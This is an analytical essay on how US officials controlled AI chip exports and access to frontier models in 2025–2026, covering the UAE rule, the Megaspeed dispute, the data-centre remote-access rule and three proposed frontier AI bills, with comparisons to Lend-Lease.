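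Expiry dates, also called sunset clauses, do more to replace the old check, because the President then needs Congress to renew the power. This partly worked when most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed the Act, though they could arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. A lapse also stops good uses of the power, so members of Congress are reluctant to allow one. Congress has renewed the Act more than fifty times since 1950, and some of its provisions never expire.

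The export control law has no such date, so Congress must rely on slower methods. Members can ask questions afterwards, as in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent six days after Commerce wrote to Anthropic. They can also refuse money, such as the $301 million BIS has requested for enforcement, up from $122 million. BIS drew a good deal of criticism at the hearing on that request. Finally, they can remove an official's discretion. The U.S. Senate's pending *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* Act would oblige the Under Secretary to require licences for certain chips, whatever he or the President preferred.

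### Three bills, and who would decide under each

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have proposed. None has passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so all three would add to the powers of a department that already runs export licensing.

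| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would test models | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary, with Commerce's AI testing centre | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release, halt a model in an emergency and limit how fast capabilities grow |

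MONITOR would come closest to giving one department regular control over domestic access to models, because no advanced model could go on sale without that department's approval. SAFE would give the Secretary the most power in a crisis. He could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, and he would have wide discretion and few published rules for the first 18 months, because most of the other measures, including many of the standards for judging his decisions, would not start until then.

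The July version of FRONTIER had the most detailed checks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that received an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, and after that to the appeals court there. Congress would receive every order, plus a report twice a year. These checks would be a great improvement on the Anthropic letter, which came with no hearing and little prospect of ordinary court review.

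Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks. Other provisions may have changed too. For MONITOR and SAFE, the usual rule is that a company can challenge a final agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act unless Congress rules that out. A single sentence like the one in the export control law would be enough to remove that right.

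As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three proposals deal with whether a model is safe enough to release, and none would have the Secretary share out chips or computing time among customers. An official could still favour one company by approving its model quickly and taking months over a competitor's, so deadlines and written reasons would matter as much as the right to appeal.

The July FRONTIER text also tried to stop officials from restricting models by private letter. It would have made its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still have sent Anthropic a letter under export law if it gave a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would use the model.

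## What officials did with AI chips and model access in 2025 and 2026

No single official did Hopkins's job for AI in 2025 and 2026. The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, issued most of the formal decisions about chips. A part-time White House adviser campaigned for some of those decisions, and according to Commerce, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote another. Trump could overrule all of these officials, and his family had a business tie to a foreign official whose company wanted the chips.

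### David Sacks and the Gulf chip deals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He had no department, and the Senate never voted on him. He was a special government employee, which allowed him to work for the government for up to 130 days a year while staying at his firm, Craft Ventures.

Sacks wanted American companies to sell more chips abroad, arguing that countries Washington refused to supply would build their AI on Chinese hardware. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide that dated from the last days of the Biden administration. That week Trump visited the Gulf and announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Sacks had helped to negotiate. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to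 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres there.

Critics feared that the chips would end up serving China. Sacks answered that the racks holding them stand eight feet tall and weigh about two tons, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. That is a good answer to worries about smuggling, but a Chinese company could rent time on the chips without moving them, and the inspector would find nothing missing. Commerce could forbid such rentals in individual licences, as it did in the Gulf, but it had no general rule against them until November 2026.

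Sacks's investments also drew criticism. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the person who appointed them decides the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers on this basis in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI.

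Sacks denied using the job to help himself, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government work had cost him money. His defenders also argue that few people understand the AI industry well without having worked or invested in it, and that a President who excluded them all would get worse advice. But that holds only if the adviser's bias is small compared with his knowledge. The White House judged its own adviser's conflicts, and outsiders couldn't tell whether his bias was small because his public filings did not give the value of the stakes he had kept.

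Sacks left the post in March 2026, after using up his 130 days, and became co-chairman of the President's council of science and technology advisers.

His position resembled Hopkins's in the spring of 1941. Both men advised a President who trusted them, and neither could legally release anything. But Hopkins worked full time and had no investment firm, and he seems to have had much more control over who received what. Trump publicly backed the Emirati deal from the start, yet licences moved slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Commerce did not authorise the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, until November 2025. Even if G42 had received all of them, that would have been about a third of its reported annual share.

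Commerce had reportedly withheld approval until the UAE kept its promises to invest in the United States, and it attached security and reporting conditions to the sales. The State Department hinted that it also had concerns. By early July 2026 only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42. Sacks had helped win the policy argument, but he could not make the licensing officials work faster. In 1941, when a department had finished with a British request, it was usually waiting for Roosevelt, and Hopkins could help shorten that wait.

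Four months after Sacks left, the Emiratis got better terms than any they had received while he was in the job. Aid to the Soviet Union similarly continued while Hopkins was ill in 1944. In both cases the President wanted the policy and was still in office.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

Commerce first tried to write one rule for the whole world. It sent a draft to other departments in late February 2026, but by early March the draft had run into trouble at the White House. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) quoted an industry source who called it "diffusion 2.0", after the Biden plan that Trump had dropped. Axios expected Trump to want some control over each country's level of access, because he saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other governments. Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) reported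 that Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March and gave no reason. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* adds that the war with Iran, which began at the end of February, had occupied senior officials.

Without a worldwide rule setting terms for every buyer, Washington could treat each country separately, and on 10 July the UAE got its own rule. Commerce said in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that the rule was a response to the country's help in the Iran war, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its improved export controls.

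The rule lets approved buyers in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a licence. Emirati government agencies qualify automatically, as do G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic, which had been in dispute with Commerce the month before, is not on the list. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute was a factor, because Commerce did not explain how it chose the eight companies. Anthropic may never have asked to be included, since it rents much of its computing power from companies on the list.

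Other companies can apply. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and Commerce must tell the applicant within five more days. The Secretary must consider American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of obeying export rules and its ability to do so. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. In May 2025 Trump also gave the national security post to Marco Rubio, his Secretary of State, so both required consultations could be with the same person.

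The UAE rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer may import. By contrast, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, capped shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Commerce did not ask for public comments on the UAE rule, which export law allows, and classed it as "not significant". It estimated that companies would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork.

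The experts writing in Just Security thought the administration had given away control over compute for very little. They found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They expected Israel and Saudi Arabia to want the same treatment. Ending licensing also ended the conditions Commerce had attached to earlier licences, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of the chips.

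Trump's family also had business ties to the UAE. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42. Before Commerce approved the November 2025 chip exports, he had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the President's Middle East envoy. The order of events doesn't prove that the chips were approved in return for the investment. Trump had a plausible strategic reason to favour the UAE, particularly after it sided with him in the war. But the law on officials' financial conflicts does not apply to a President, so he needed no waiver and no ethics official had to examine the matter. Commerce also said in the July rule that it intended to look favourably on chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed AI investor that Tahnoon also chairs.

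Just Security overlooks a limit on the approvals for G42 and Core42, which lapse on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply like anyone else. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners. Chips are scarce and G42 probably can't take delivery of everything it wants in nine months, so the deadline gives Washington some leverage, though not over the chips that arrive before April.

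The war may restrict the UAE more than the rule does. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the fighting, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since March. Later in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. The Just Security experts estimate that a six-month delay, modest war insurance and a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, would probably make an Emirati data centre less profitable than an American one. Permission to ship was not the tightest constraint in the Persian Gulf in 1942 either, when supplies for the Soviet Union piled up at Iranian ports.

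### Megaspeed, and who held the pen

By November 2026 the administration's dispute over chips had moved to Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It used chips in Malaysia and elsewhere to rent computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspected it of also sending chips to China, but Megaspeed had said there was no evidence of that.

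Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted Commerce to add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that he confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room. On 13 November he made the complaint on television. *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* (Catalini and Rugaber) reports him saying that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US trade representative had favoured a listing for months. He said, "Commerce has the pen." *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) likewise describes Commerce as the only department with the power to act.

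The export regulations are less clear about that. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides by majority vote which companies to add to the list. If Bessent was right about the other departments' views, they seem to have had a majority. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it may have been able to prevent a vote. The other departments may also have held back because they weren't sure what Trump wanted.

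Trump's explanation supports that second possibility. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said that he understood both sides. Lutnick's critics instead pointed to his reportedly close relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose ties to Megaspeed's former head had become a scandal that month. A person familiar with Commerce's investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened.

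Commerce had also done more than Bessent implied in his complaint. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited its sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Officials may reasonably hold back a public sanction during a criminal investigation, though that doesn't explain why four other agencies thought the delay was a mistake.

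Most of this argument would have stayed private if Bessent had not gone on television. In 1941, officials who thought Hopkins was wrong had few ways to say so without seeming to attack Roosevelt. Bessent could attack Lutnick because Lutnick held an official post with legal duties, and people could see what he had failed to do.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November, three days after Bessent's interview, Commerce filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So Commerce had formal authority over the rule, but by its own account others decided its contents.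 The press release gives no reason for disclosing this, though Commerce may have wanted to share the credit or to direct industry's blame to the others.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. The new rule therefore regulates the chips instead. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate owners are based in those countries. It covers later changes of use too, so a data centre that bought its chips for other customers can't switch to Chinese ones without permission.

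Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. Data centres that work as one system count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between them.

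The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires him to consult either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser first, whereas the July rule required him to consult both. Commerce listed the first five countries for an "unacceptable risk of diversion" but gave no figure for how much risk is unacceptable. It also warned that it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system.

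In *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (TIME), Wang (2026) wrote that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. That is true of the choice of countries, where the standard is vague and he has to consult only one colleague. He has less discretion over which data centres need a licence to serve Chinese companies, because that depends on a numerical computing threshold that a company can check for itself. Once the company applies, he has more discretion again, because Commerce will review applications case by case.

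Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. If Commerce refuses a licence, the exporter can appeal under the general export regulations, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau that refused it.

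The rule took effect on 19 November, but Commerce will take public comments until 19 January. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve the practice of taking comments after a rule takes effect for emergencies. Commerce had known for at least seventeen years that companies could rent computing power across borders, so the scandal probably explains the timing better than any new discovery. Even so, the rule closed a real gap. Commerce acted after the House had passed a bill to cover remote access but before the Senate had.

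John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But Morrison Foerster's lawyers thought some of Commerce's statements were open to challenge, specifically those about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal.

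The new control also fixed part of what the Just Security experts had objected to in July. Approved buyers in the UAE don't need a licence merely because of their location, but the July rule left controls on particular uses in place, so the new limit on serving Chinese companies applies to them. If G42 planned to rent a Chinese company the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, an exporter who knew of the plan would need a licence to supply the chips. However, the UAE was not added to the list of risky countries.

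The same document formally removed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, eighteen months after Commerce announced the change. In the meantime, the regulations still required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but officials enforced this only for some destinations and buyers. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A July letter to the Under Secretary, on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put "rescission" in quotation marks and criticised it for opening loopholes, one of which might be letting advanced chips reach Beijing. Exporters could not have known from the published regulations alone which parts officials would enforce, so an official's power to suspend rules informally may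 be as important as the power to write them.

### Allies and the strongest models

In early July 2026, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the administration was blocking allies from the world's most powerful AI models. The article doesn't identify who made that decision or under what law. The clearest formal act behind it was the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic about foreign users, which treated British users the same as Russian ones.

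After Lutnick withdrew the letter on 30 June, there was no public order against allies, but they still lacked full access. Anthropic and the administration were continuing Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, so they can find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic had earlier announced plans to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was still asking to join. Its spokesman said it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, in the meantime. "Blocking" is therefore too strong a word for the whole period.

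OpenAI had also released its GPT-5.6 model in stages in June, because of what Axios called government concerns. No published order required this. The Commerce Department had the formal power, but it is not known whether Lutnick, somebody in the White House or Trump decided which allies should wait. The companies also had their own reasons to release such models slowly. When a government asks why it was refused access, officials and companies can each say the other made the decision.

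The stated aim was just as unclear. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way in business. Concern about hackers would justify withholding a dangerous model from anyone, in any country, who could not protect it, but annoyance at European regulation or energy policy would justify different rules. An ally that does not know which reason applies can do little to qualify for access.

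Allies objected mainly to having no part in the process. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, wanted "trusted partners" to help set common standards rather than have standards imposed on them. In 1942, British officers sat on the Munitions Assignments Board in Washington. They often lost, but they heard the arguments and could appeal. No allied official has a comparable role in decisions about AI models. The European Union sent a delegation to Washington to discuss a technology dialogue, but it first had to settle what the dialogue would cover and how often the two sides would meet.

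Washington's policies on models and chips were also inconsistent. For eighteen days in June, the letter to Anthropic barred an engineer in Abu Dhabi from using the company's newest models. Ten days after the letter lapsed, the UAE gained almost unrestricted access to the chips for building its own models. Several European governments joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains in the same period while still waiting for access to models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were concluding they should work with American technology where they could and build around what they couldn't get. If enough governments build around American technology, an American official who allocates access will have less to bargain with.

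### The recent decisions beside Lend-Lease

The recent decisions have few of the restraints that Congress put on Lend-Lease, though they have some that the 1941 Act lacked.

| | Lend-Lease Act, 1941 | Gulf chip licences, 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 | Data-centre rule, November 2026 | Allies' access to models, mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on spending or quantity | Congress voted the money and capped transfers of existing goods | Quantity set in each licence | No cap for approved buyers | Computing threshold triggers a licence; case-by-case decision after that | None published |
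| Consultation | Army or Navy chief, for existing goods | State, Defense and Energy could review | State and the national security adviser | State or the national security adviser, to add a country | None needed for the Anthropic letter, according to Commerce |
| Reports to Congress | At least every 90 days | Yearly report on export controls in general | The same yearly report | The same yearly report | No regular report on access |
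| Expiry | 30 June 1943 unless renewed | Usually four years for a licence | 6 April 2027, for G42 and Core42 only | In force until Commerce changes it | No date; Commerce withdrew the letter after 18 days |
| Appeal | None in the Act | To the Under Secretary at Commerce | None in the rule | To the Under Secretary, for a refused licence | A user's lawsuit, which the withdrawal may have ended |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule in the Act | Waivers for Sacks; Trump family's crypto tie | Trump family's crypto tie | Lutnick's reported closeness to Nvidia's chief | No published safeguards |

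The first row matters most. Because the buyer pays Nvidia, a Secretary could approve exports worth more than the first Lend-Lease appropriation, adjusted for inflation, without asking Congress for money.

Safeguards against conflicts of interest were weaker in 1941. The Lend-Lease Act had no rule on them, and the main protection was Roosevelt's confidence in Hopkins. Sacks at least needed written waivers, which reporters could read and criticise. The weak point today is the President, because the conflict law does not cover him. A law that restrained only his adviser would not have applied to the Emirati investment in the President's family's company.

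It is too early to judge these decisions by their results. Historians can count the tanks that left for the Soviet Union in 1942, but Commerce has not published how many chips have reached G42 or what they are used for. The timing of the Emirati investment is not enough to establish whether it influenced Trump, who might have made the same decisions without it. The officials may one day leave letters or testify under oath, as some of Roosevelt's did, but so far much of the evidence is anonymous or comes from colleagues who were quarrelling.

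None of the cases tested the best argument for a single official, which is that one person can act quickly in an emergency. Commerce acted against Anthropic within hours, but outsiders still can't tell whether the danger required it. The Gulf licences took six months and the Megaspeed dispute lasted longer, although one department was in charge of both. No official tried to divide computing time among American users, which is the power that would be easiest to use against opponents at home.

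Commerce has given itself until 17 February to decide which data centres may keep serving Chinese companies, and its approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April. If it publishes its reasons, outsiders will be able to compare how it treats a company with ties to the President's family with how it treats companies without such ties.
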